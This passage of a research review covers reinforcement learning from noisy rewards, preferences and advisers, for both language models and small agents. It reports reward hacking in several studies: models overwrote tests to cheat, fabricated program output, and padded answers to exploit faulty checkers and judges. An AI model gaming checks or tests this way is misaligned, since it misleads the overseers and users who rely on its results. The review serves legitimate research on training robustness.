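Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies overstated how well training works with bad data. They rechecked the incorrect answer key from *Spurious Rewards*, which consisted of the model's own mistakes, and found that about 16 per cent of the "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised a correct answer written in a different form. They removed the right answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored nine points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, and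 no better than when they rewarded it only for putting its answer in a box.

This is a good objection to the result with incorrect answers. It doesn't affect the result with coin tosses, which used no answer key.

Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong answers in the key. The model's average score over several tests fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They conclude that no error rate is safe. However, the loss grew roughly in proportion to the error rate, so these results don't suggest that the first few errors undo most of the benefit.

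The source of the wrong answers mattered too. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with random numbers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. When they used the model's own mistakes as the key, it still scored higher than before training if it had only one attempt per problem. Because it already tended to make those mistakes, it earned far more reward from that key than from the correct one, and it then explored fewer alternatives. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

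Zhu and Kang found similar losses with errors that people had made. BIRD is a data set for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its examples and had to correct 372. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples. An algorithm designed to compensate for random errors did not reliably recover the loss, probably because these errors depended on the question.

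### Reversed preferences

Reversed preferences also do limited damage when they are random. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) measured how often a trained model's answers beat other answers. When less than 30 per cent of the preferences were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The first errors did the least damage in these experiments, contrary to the claim about small amounts of bad advice. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the preferences were wrong, but was harmful at 50 per cent.

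A later paper, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), found even smaller drops in performance. One method it tested, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on preference pairs without a reward model, so it isn't strictly reinforcement learning. With this method, reversing 20 per cent of the preferences in a data set from the AI company Anthropic lowered the win rate from 84.5 to 81.8 per cent, and reversing 40 per cent lowered it to 79.6. On a second data set, the win rate fell from 60.3 to 58.3 and then to 55.5 per cent. The paper's own method, which limits the influence of suspicious pairs, still had a win rate of 82.1 per cent on the Anthropic data with 40 per cent reversed.

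Lv and colleagues studied the next stage, where a reward model turns preferences into rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions using reward models that were 85, 75 or 65 per cent accurate. The language model trained with the most accurate reward model won only four per cent more comparisons than it lost against the one trained with the 75 per cent accurate reward model, but 25 per cent more against the one trained with the 65 per cent accurate reward model. The least accurate reward model also gave most answers similar scores, which may also have contributed to the gap.

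The average error rate is less informative when the errors all concern the same kind of answer. Suppose 2 per cent of the pairs compare an answer that flatters the user with one that doesn't, and the data wrongly favour flattery in all of them. A reward model trained on these data could be right about the other 98 per cent of pairs and still reward flattery every time. The effect on training is the same whether the people who compared the answers shared a bias or someone corrupted the data on purpose. The worst-case bounds on corrupted data also allow for concentrated errors, since they assume an adversary can choose where the errors go. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which errors that depended on the content of the examples significantly degraded a method built to withstand random errors.

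### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base to add and subtract long decimal numbers, and built specific faults into an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker had no faults, accuracy rose from about 20 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent.

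| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones at random, 20% or 50% of the time | Slower, mostly with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every right answer written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving early |
| Accepts close answers, but only if they are too high (or only if too low) | Worse than accepting both |
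| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to 0.6% |

Rewarding the word "Certainly" taught the model to start with that word, after which it mostly reasoned correctly. Once every answer contained the word, every answer got the same reward, so the model had nothing left to learn from. Rewarding the word "python" taught the model to abandon a method that worked and instead write a program it could not run and make up the output.

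Egashira and colleagues found that the effect of consistently rewarding a pattern by mistake depended on how often the model already produced it and on whether answers with that pattern tended to be right. When those answers were usually wrong, training collapsed if the pattern was common. If the pattern was rare, it became rarer still and did not affect training. The researchers attribute this decline to the pattern getting no reinforcement from rewards for right answers.

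The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much a checker harmed training. A checker that accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted errors in both directions, but it did more harm. The error rate also changed during training. A checker that accepted close answers was soon approving almost every wrong answer, because the model had learned to give answers that were close enough. In the table-cleaning experiment, by contrast, a program kept the adviser's accuracy constant, whatever the robot learned.

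False negatives were easier to overcome, because the model earned more reward by avoiding them. When the checker rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic.

These faults were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with real judges. One language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that opened as if they were about to reason. When a model was trained against it, 94 per cent of the model's answers ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A set of incomplete Python tests did not cause this kind of failure. The tests passed many wrong programs and raised the reward during training by about eight points,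 but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) shows that two equally accurate judges can have very different effects on training. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to answer medical questions and measured how well each judge agreed with three stronger models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma 4 26B scored 0.76 and produced one of the best-trained models. Qwen3 8B also scored about 0.76 as a judge of its own answers, but training with it left the model worse than before. The researchers did not establish the cause, but one possibility is that a model judging itself approves of its own mistakes.

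Even a few bad examples given before reinforcement learning can matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which models learning to program could cheat by overwriting the tests. Six models first studied worked examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Of eight models trained without the examples, two also learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off instead of collapsing. The examples may have made cheating more harmful without making it much more common, though there were too few models to be sure.

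Checking some answers properly helps because it gives the model correct rewards that the faulty checker can't override. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step, models that would have stopped improving learned almost as much as with perfect feedback throughout. Preventing a collapse required the perfect checker on every second step.

### What carries over from the small tasks

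The break-even point from the table-cleaning task does not apply to language models. Advice in that task stopped being useful at about 80 per cent accuracy, but random labels can still train a capable language model when only slightly more than half of them are right. Feedback in these experiments does not dictate the language model's actions, and later labels can outweigh a wrong one, as in the Advise algorithm of Griffith and colleagues.

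A language model also starts with far more knowledge. The robot's first Q-values were random, while a pretrained model may need only a little reinforcement to use abilities it already has. Much of the evidence for robustness therefore concerns existing abilities. It is weaker evidence that a model would be robust when learning something new, which would depend more on correct feedback.

Repeated errors are also a danger for language models. The agent in Mountain Car that always obeyed its stored advice got stuck by repeating a few errors. A model that writes "Certainly" to satisfy a checker is more like the simulated dogs that paced up and down for praise, because both found a behavior that was easier than the task and earned as much reward.

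It is uncertain how far these findings extend to other language models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that used a faulty checker to train a model on long tasks in which it acts as an agent, for example by changing files or using other software. Those tasks are more like table cleaning than mathematics problems are, because one wrong action can make the rest of the attempt useless.

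## How often are advisers wrong, and how far should a learner trust them?

In one small trial, people who knew how to solve a simple task gave correct recommendations about 95 per cent of the time, while people who judged individual moves in the same task were right only about half the time. In a hand check of one language model's recommendations, 73 per cent were correct. Whether a learner should follow such advice depends on how well it would do without the advice and how much harm a wrong move does, so no single level of accuracy is high enough for every task.

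### How accurate people are

In the 2022 trial by Bignold and colleagues, twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each trained a simulated car in Mountain Car. Ten recommended pushing left or right, and the other ten pressed a key to approve or disapprove of the car's last move. All twenty first heard a five-minute introduction that included the best strategy, so the trial measured how well people pass on a solution they already know. They had half a second to respond at each step and stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

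In their 2021 paper on stored advice, Bignold and colleagues report that the recommendations were 94.87 per cent accurate, about twice the 48.47 per cent for the judgements. Students who gave recommendations also responded more often, on 47 per cent of steps compared with 27 per cent for those who gave judgements.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that late key presses explain much of the gap in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the best push stays the same for many steps, so a recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still right. But a late judgement applies to a different move, which an untrained car has often picked at random. The location of the errors fits this explanation. Wrong recommendations were most common in the middle of the valley, where the best push changes direction, while wrong judgements showed no clear pattern.

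The judgements may have contained almost no information about the moves they were attached to. On average, 66 per cent of them were positive. Suppose the students had approved of 66 per cent of moves without looking, and the car had made the best move 45 per cent of the time. Their judgements would have been right 0.66 × 0.45 + 0.34 × 0.55, or 48 per cent, of the time, almost exactly the measured figure. This is only a plausibility check, because the paper doesn't report how often the car made the best move. Matching each key press to the move one step earlier would test the explanation better, but the paper doesn't report that either.

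The trial had only ten people in each group, too few to give a reliable accuracy for people in general. Bignold and colleagues also counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as statistically significant, instead of the usual 0.05, and justified this by the small sample. They probably chose that limit to include one of their comparisons, on how well the students thought the car followed their advice, which has a p-value of exactly 0.1146. The difference in how often the students responded is also significant only under this higher limit. The difference in accuracy would be significant even at 0.05, because it is very large compared with the variation between students.

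People who misunderstand the task can be much less accurate, and their errors occur in particular states. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert had 28 people help a robot sort objects into boxes. The robot was supposed to sort by weight, but nobody told the advisers this, and the objects and boxes had matching colours. The advisers gave good advice about approaching and grasping the objects, but much worse advice about which box to use.

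### How accurate language models are

*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* bases the 73 per cent figure on a hand check of 30 of a language model's recommendations. With so few, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 56 to 86 per cent. The tasks came from BabyAI, a collection of simulated rooms in which an agent follows simple instructions. The model was given each room as a map made of letters and misread about a quarter of the maps. When it read the map correctly, its reasoning was sound 84 per cent of the time.

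The agent received a recommendation every five steps and could ignore it. The researchers also trained agents with perfect recommendations from a planning program, so we can see how much of the potential benefit was lost.

| Task | No recommendations | Language model | Perfect recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
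| Pick up an object at a described location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The language model's advice provided about half the benefit of perfect advice in the hardest task, but less than a twentieth in the door task. In the easiest task, every agent eventually succeeded, but those with the language model's advice reached a 50 per cent success rate nine times sooner than those without it.

Some of the original gain in the hardest task may have been luck. Success with the language model's advice fell from 29.5 to 20.4 per cent when the researchers also gave the agent the text of its instructions, which shouldn't have made the task harder. The paper also doesn't report the advice's accuracy for each task, so the advice may have been worse in the door task.

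Obeying a language model at every step can be worse than having no adviser. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* tested two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 as advisers in two BabyAI tasks, one of which was going to an object. Agents that always asked and normally did what the model recommended earned significantly less reward than agents that never asked. The agents had some training before the comparison began, and the model's wrong recommendations kept overriding a policy that was improving by itself. In the other study, advice sped up learning in the go-to-object task, probably in part because the agent could ignore it.

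Language models can also make the same mistake repeatedly. When Kadkol and Wong had a language model write rules for advising an agent, the advice sometimes made the agent alternate between the same few actions or walk in a closed loop. They then wrote three sets of rules by hand to imitate the range of quality they had seen. The worst set was based only on the square directly ahead, so its advice might be to open a door before fetching the key. In the easier two of the three tasks, agents ended up with similar rewards whichever set they used, and bad rules mainly slowed their learning at the start.

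### When following advice pays

Suppose that following a right recommendation gains the learner G compared with its own choice, and following a wrong one loses it D. With an adviser of accuracy C, following pays on average if

$$C\,G > (1-C)\,D, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad C > \frac{D}{G+D}$$

With G = 0.1 and D = 1, the threshold is 0.91. The students who recommended moves would exceed it, but the language model, with 73 per cent accuracy, would not. Advice that is 95 per cent accurate is worth following as long as a wrong recommendation loses less than about 18 times what a right one gains. For advice that is 73 per cent accurate, the limit is less than three times.

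The threshold rises as the learner improves. Let V stand for the reward the learner can expect after a move. Then G is V(right) − V(own) and D is V(own) − V(wrong), so the threshold becomes

$$\frac{V_{\text{own}}-V_{\text{wrong}}}{V_{\text{right}}-V_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The break-even accuracy is the value of the learner's own choice on a scale where wrong advice is 0 and right advice is 1. A learner whose own choices are no better than wrong advice should follow any adviser who is sometimes right. A learner that always chooses correctly gains nothing from advice. If the adviser's mistakes do as much harm as the learner's own, the learner should follow whoever is right more often. The break-even accuracy for fatal moves, 1 − e/f, is the same rule applied to survival alone.

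The threshold also differs from state to state. Suppose a state has seven moves. The right one is worth 0.9, five waste a little time and are worth 0.88, and one is fatal and worth −1. In a second state, all six wrong moves only waste time. The table shows the accuracy an adviser needs in each state, for a beginner that moves at random and for a trained learner that knows the right move but still explores with ε = 0.1.

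| What wrong advice does | Beginner | Trained learner |
|---|---|---|
| Wastes a little time | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Always picks the fatal move | 0.85 | 0.98 |

In both states, therefore, a beginner should obey an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, but a trained learner should not.

The rule has limits in practice. It requires the values of the moves, which the learner is still trying to learn. It also requires the adviser's accuracy in the present state, which can be far from its average over the whole task. Finally, it counts only the immediate gain or loss. A beginner also learns from the result of a recommended move, so following advice slightly below the threshold may still help in the long run.

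### Fading out the adviser

The simplest approach is to set how often the learner follows advice. A fixed rate discards good and bad advice equally, as the table-cleaning experiments showed. A falling rate suits the break-even rule better, because the accuracy needed for advice to help rises as the learner improves. *Probabilistic policy reuse* uses a falling rate. It needs no estimate of the adviser's accuracy, but someone has to decide how quickly the rate should fall.

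In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) wanted a learner that could use any extra reward from an adviser, learn faster if the advice was good, and still find the best policy if it was bad. An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, seemed to meet these goals. It learns the long-term value of the adviser's rewards and uses the result as a changing potential, Φ, for reward shaping.

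Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof that this was safe. An ordinary potential depends only on the state, so it shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount. In the earlier method, Φ also depends on the action. The learned value of an action is then its true value minus the current Φ(s, a), and subtracting Φ can change which action ranks highest. The original proof subtracted the starting value of Φ, which is zero, instead of the current one.

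They confirmed the problem in a two-by-two grid, with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even when it explored more. Adding the current Φ back to each value fixed this, but good advice then slowed the agent down instead of helping. Φ keeps changing during training, so the correction does not exactly cancel the extra rewards the agent received earlier. With good advice, the difference discouraged the recommended moves.

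Their own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the task's reward alone. The agent learns its ordinary Q-values and, in a separate table, the long-term value A of the adviser's rewards. When it is not exploring, it picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+\xi\,A(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to zero. After that, the adviser has no influence, and the agent can find the best policy no matter how bad the advice was. PIES found the best policy in the small grid with the misleading adviser, and with good advice it sped up learning in a larger grid and in the pole-balancing task. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the two methods this way.

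However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of fading separately for good and bad advice. In the small grid, the weight fell to zero over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and over 50 for the good one. A user who doesn't know whether their adviser is good or bad can't do this. The agent is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually at either speed, but the time it takes may be very different.

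In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) let the agent use its past results to choose, before each episode, whether to follow the adviser or its own policy. This resembles a bandit problem with two actions, except that the agent's own policy improves with practice. A standard bandit algorithm assumes that average rewards stay the same, so it may keep picking a mediocre adviser that does better at first and give the agent's own policy too little practice to catch up.

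Their simplest solution, Lazy PIES, chooses between the adviser and the agent's own policy with equal probability until the adviser's average return falls below that of the agent's policy, then drops the adviser permanently. Suppose the adviser's return is always 0.6, while the return of the agent's own policy rises steadily from 0 to 1 over its first 100 episodes in control and then stays at 1. The agent's policy overtakes the adviser after 60 episodes in control, but its average return, which includes the early failures, takes 125 episodes to do so. Since the agent's policy controls only about half the episodes, the agent drops the adviser after about 250 episodes in total. A standard algorithm that gave the agent's own policy one episode in twenty would take about 2,500.

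Lazy PIES never drops the agent's own policy, so a bad adviser can't trap the agent permanently. But it can drop a good adviser after a run of bad luck. Two more complicated versions use confidence limits to make this less likely. All three versions evaluate the adviser over whole episodes, so they can't keep someone's good advice about grasping an object while ignoring their bad advice about where to put it.

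### Judging advice by its results

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues developed an algorithm called REPaIR that corrects evaluative feedback separately for each state and action. It requires a correct task reward, because otherwise nothing would show whether the task or the adviser was right. It works as follows:

1. During an episode, the agent records each state, action and label.
2. At the end, it adds up the episode's reward. For each action it took in each state, it remembers the highest total it has ever earned in an episode that included that action.
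3. It rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is its trust in a "right" label for that action. Its trust in a "wrong" label is 1 minus this number.
4. It keeps labels with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

For example, suppose the remembered totals range from −20 to 80, and the best episode that included an action earned 70. A "right" label for this action has a trust of 0.9, and a "wrong" label has a trust of 0.1. With the limits used for policy shaping, the agent keeps labels with a trust of 0.35 or above, reverses those at 0.05 or below, and discards the rest. It would therefore keep the "right" label and discard the "wrong" one.

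Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to policy shaping and to versions of control sharing and action biasing. All three methods have a setting for how much to trust the feedback. The researchers fixed this setting at 0.8 with REPaIR and compared the results with ten different settings without REPaIR, in a task where a robot puts four objects in one bin and two in another. Each cell shows how many of the ten settings REPaIR significantly beat, then how many it significantly lost to.

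| States with correct feedback | Control sharing | Action biasing | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the feedback was wrong in most states. With feedback that was correct in 80 per cent of states, it beat none of the ten settings for control sharing and lost to four. It did better against policy shaping, but that comparison was easier because five of the ten settings assumed an accuracy below 0.5, which makes the learner reverse every label. Those five are poor choices when the adviser is always right, and they probably account for most of the six settings that REPaIR beat in the last row.

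Advice can still help when the adviser's accuracy is unknown. With the trust setting left at 0.8, policy shaping with REPaIR learned better than an unassisted agent whenever the feedback was correct in at least 60 per cent of states. On a real robot that had to grasp a cup, REPaIR had the best average, but with five runs per method the differences were not significant. The feedback in that test came from a camera, and the robot's gripper completely blocked the camera's view in a quarter of positions.

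The formula also has a weakness that may explain some of the losses with perfect feedback. REPaIR records only the best episode that included each action, so a wrong action that can be undone looks nearly as good as the right one. A perfect episode in the bin task earns 94, and the robot can still earn 92 if it puts in one object too many and takes it out again. The trust in feedback that correctly labels the extra object "wrong" is then at most 0.02, which is low enough for the agent to reverse the label under the limits for policy shaping and control sharing.

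REPaIR also cannot protect a learner the first time it receives wrong action advice, because the learner has to follow the advice to see the result. The learner can check feedback before using it, since feedback comes after the move.

### Learning where the adviser is unreliable

Scherf and colleagues adapted this idea to action advice in an algorithm called LUNAA. It calculates a level of trust for each recommendation in each state from three signals, and uses the lowest of them:

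- *Consistency*, based on the last ten recommendations in that state. If eight of the ten agree, the signal is 0.6. If only half agree, it is zero.
- *Results*, calculated from the best episode in which the adviser gave that recommendation, as in REPaIR.
- *Hesitation*, estimated from the adviser's response time and facial movements.

The agent then rejects the recommendation with probability at least 1 minus this trust. It also becomes more confident in its own policy over time, so it eventually rejects advice in every state.

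LUNAA was tested in a four-by-five grid, where the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and -100 for walking into a fire. A simulated adviser gave advice for the first 20 episodes and was right in every state but one. When its recommendations in that state varied, LUNAA's first two signals were enough to make the agent learn faster than it did alone or with advice that simply faded over time.

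If the adviser always gave the same wrong recommendation in that state, these signals did not help. Both the agent using them and an agent with fading advice learned significantly more slowly than an agent without advice. A consistent mistake in a single state was enough to make an otherwise perfect adviser harmful. This is some of the clearest evidence that a small amount of bad advice can do serious damage, though the grid was tiny and the agents stored the advice they received.

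Simulated hesitation solved the problem, as long as the adviser hesitated when it was wrong. The agent still learned faster with the adviser than alone if the adviser seemed uncertain about half of its correct advice, but it learned more slowly than alone if the adviser seemed certain about half of its incorrect advice.

Real people don't always hesitate when they are wrong. In the sorting task with misleading colours, advisers who received no feedback on their choice of box made more mistakes when choosing boxes than in the rest of their advice, but responded slightly faster (1.60 seconds compared with 1.81). In a later task, they knew that the robot sorted by weight but had to guess the weight of some unfamiliar objects. They took 2.56 seconds for these and 1.17 seconds for familiar ones. Response time can therefore reveal that someone is guessing, but not that they have misunderstood the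 task. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

LUNAA did work with the real advice from the task with misleading colours. When researchers replayed that advice for eight episodes, agents that judged it by its consistency and results learned faster than agents given fading advice or none. An agent that has earned 10 for correctly sorting an object has evidence against a recommendation that never earns more than −10. The failure in the grid suggests that an agent can get such evidence too late if it rarely has the chance to try the alternative.

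### Allowing for noise in larger tasks

These methods keep records for each state, so they don't work if states hardly ever repeat. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, trained a neural network to predict whether an action is right from labels given in other states. If the network estimates that an action is right with probability y, it should expect a "right" label with probability

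$$y\,C+(1-y)(1-C)$$

Training adjusts y to fit the labels. With C = 0.75, even an action that is certainly right is expected to get a "wrong" label a quarter of the time, so the network doesn't have to fit every contradictory label. The agent multiplies the network's estimates by its own action probabilities, as in the original policy shaping, and gradually reduces their influence.

The researchers tested this on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. A trained agent labelled every tenth move during the first 10,000 steps, or about 1,000 moves. The table shows the area under the reward curve, in millions, which measures both how fast the arm learned and how well it did.

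| Correct labels | No feedback | Average of 100 random configurations | Best of ten configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| 60% | 13.5 | 13.3 | 14.4 |

When 75 per cent of the labels were correct, the agents kept 27 per cent of the benefit on average, and 45 per cent with the best configuration. A large loss is expected, because a yes-or-no label with that accuracy carries only about a fifth of the information in a perfect one. When 60 per cent were correct, neither the average result nor the best configuration's result differed significantly from the result without feedback.

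The method needs the value of C, and Wei and colleagues gave it the true value each time. They did not test it with a wrong value or with errors concentrated in certain states.

### Asking only when advice might help

A learner can also limit its exposure to errors by asking less often. The agents of Golivand and colleagues, which asked only about their most uncertain states, measured uncertainty by entropy, which for action probabilities π is

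$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

With four equally likely actions, this gives 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, it gives 0.17.

This determines when to ask for advice, but not whether to trust the answer. Golivand and colleagues describe their advice as a soft constraint that the agent can abandon if the advice turns out to be bad. But whenever the agent follows a stored recommendation, their algorithm also raises the value of that action above that of every other action in the same state. A wrong recommendation would get the same boost. They did not test wrong answers, and they leave the adviser's reliability to future work.

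Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to when advice is useful. An agent may be in an unfamiliar state where every reasonable estimate favours the same move, so advice would not change its choice. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, agents that asked whenever they were uncertain asked in almost every state and did worse than agents that never asked.

The method proposed there estimates the value of an answer before the agent asks for it. The agent predicts the answers that the language model might give. For each one, it works out what it would do, which may be to ignore the answer, and how much reward it would gain. It averages these gains, subtracts a margin for error, and asks only if the result exceeds the price of a question. After receiving an answer, the agent uses a separate test to decide whether to follow it.

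In the task of going to an object, this raised the average return by about 0.03 compared with never asking. The agents asked roughly 80 questions over 60 episodes, while agents that always asked used roughly 3,400. In the second task there was no measurable gain, but the agents still asked roughly 60 questions, so they had not learned that the answers did not help.

The elaborate method for choosing when to ask may not have mattered. Agents that asked the same number of questions at the start of training did about as well. Turning off the test that decided whether to follow an answer also made no measurable difference. The benefit seems to have come from asking a few questions instead of thousands, which a simple fading schedule would also achieve.

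An agent may also follow advice it can recognise as bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) studied language-model agents that carried out tasks while another model advised them. On average, every model tested gave a negative value to actions recommended by a malicious adviser and a positive value to those recommended by a helpful one. Malicious advice still lowered the performance of Claude Opus 4.8 by 75 per cent in web navigation and by 10 per cent in code merging. These agents did not learn by reinforcement from the advice, but the result shows that a good estimate of an adviser's reliability is not enough if the agent doesn't act on it.

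### What distrust costs

Protecting a learner against bad advice usually reduces the benefit it gets from good advice. For example, the Advise algorithm lost almost all the benefit of an 80 per cent accurate adviser when it was set to assume 55 per cent accuracy, because it then needed about seven labels to shift its odds as much as one label should have.

Other methods had similar losses. With perfect feedback, REPaIR did worse than half of the fixed settings for control sharing and six of the ten for action biasing. In the grid experiment of Scherf and colleagues, agents whose confidence in their own policy rose too early wasted useful advice. The corrected version of dynamic potential-based advice was safe but made good advice useless. When the method for valuing questions was tested with a margin for error large enough to satisfy its theorem, the margin was larger than any possible gain,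 so the agent never asked anything.

The break-even rule helps estimate whether it is worse to ignore advice early in training or follow it late. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a state with one fatal move, the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time but always picks the fatal move when wrong. A beginner loses about 0.19 in expected reward each time it ignores a recommendation, while a trained learner loses about 0.07 each time it follows one. With this adviser, the beginner's loss is nearly three times as large, which favours learners that start by following advice and gradually rely on it less.

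Even a beginner loses about 0.23 per recommendation by obeying an adviser who is right 73 per cent of the time. Lowering obedience would reduce this loss but could never turn it into a gain. Blocking the fatal move would produce a gain, because the worst advice could then only waste a little time. The adviser accuracy that a beginner needs in this state would fall from 85 per cent to 17 per cent. The learner would need information about which moves are fatal, as the robot had in the earlier versions of the table-cleaning task, but no information about the adviser.
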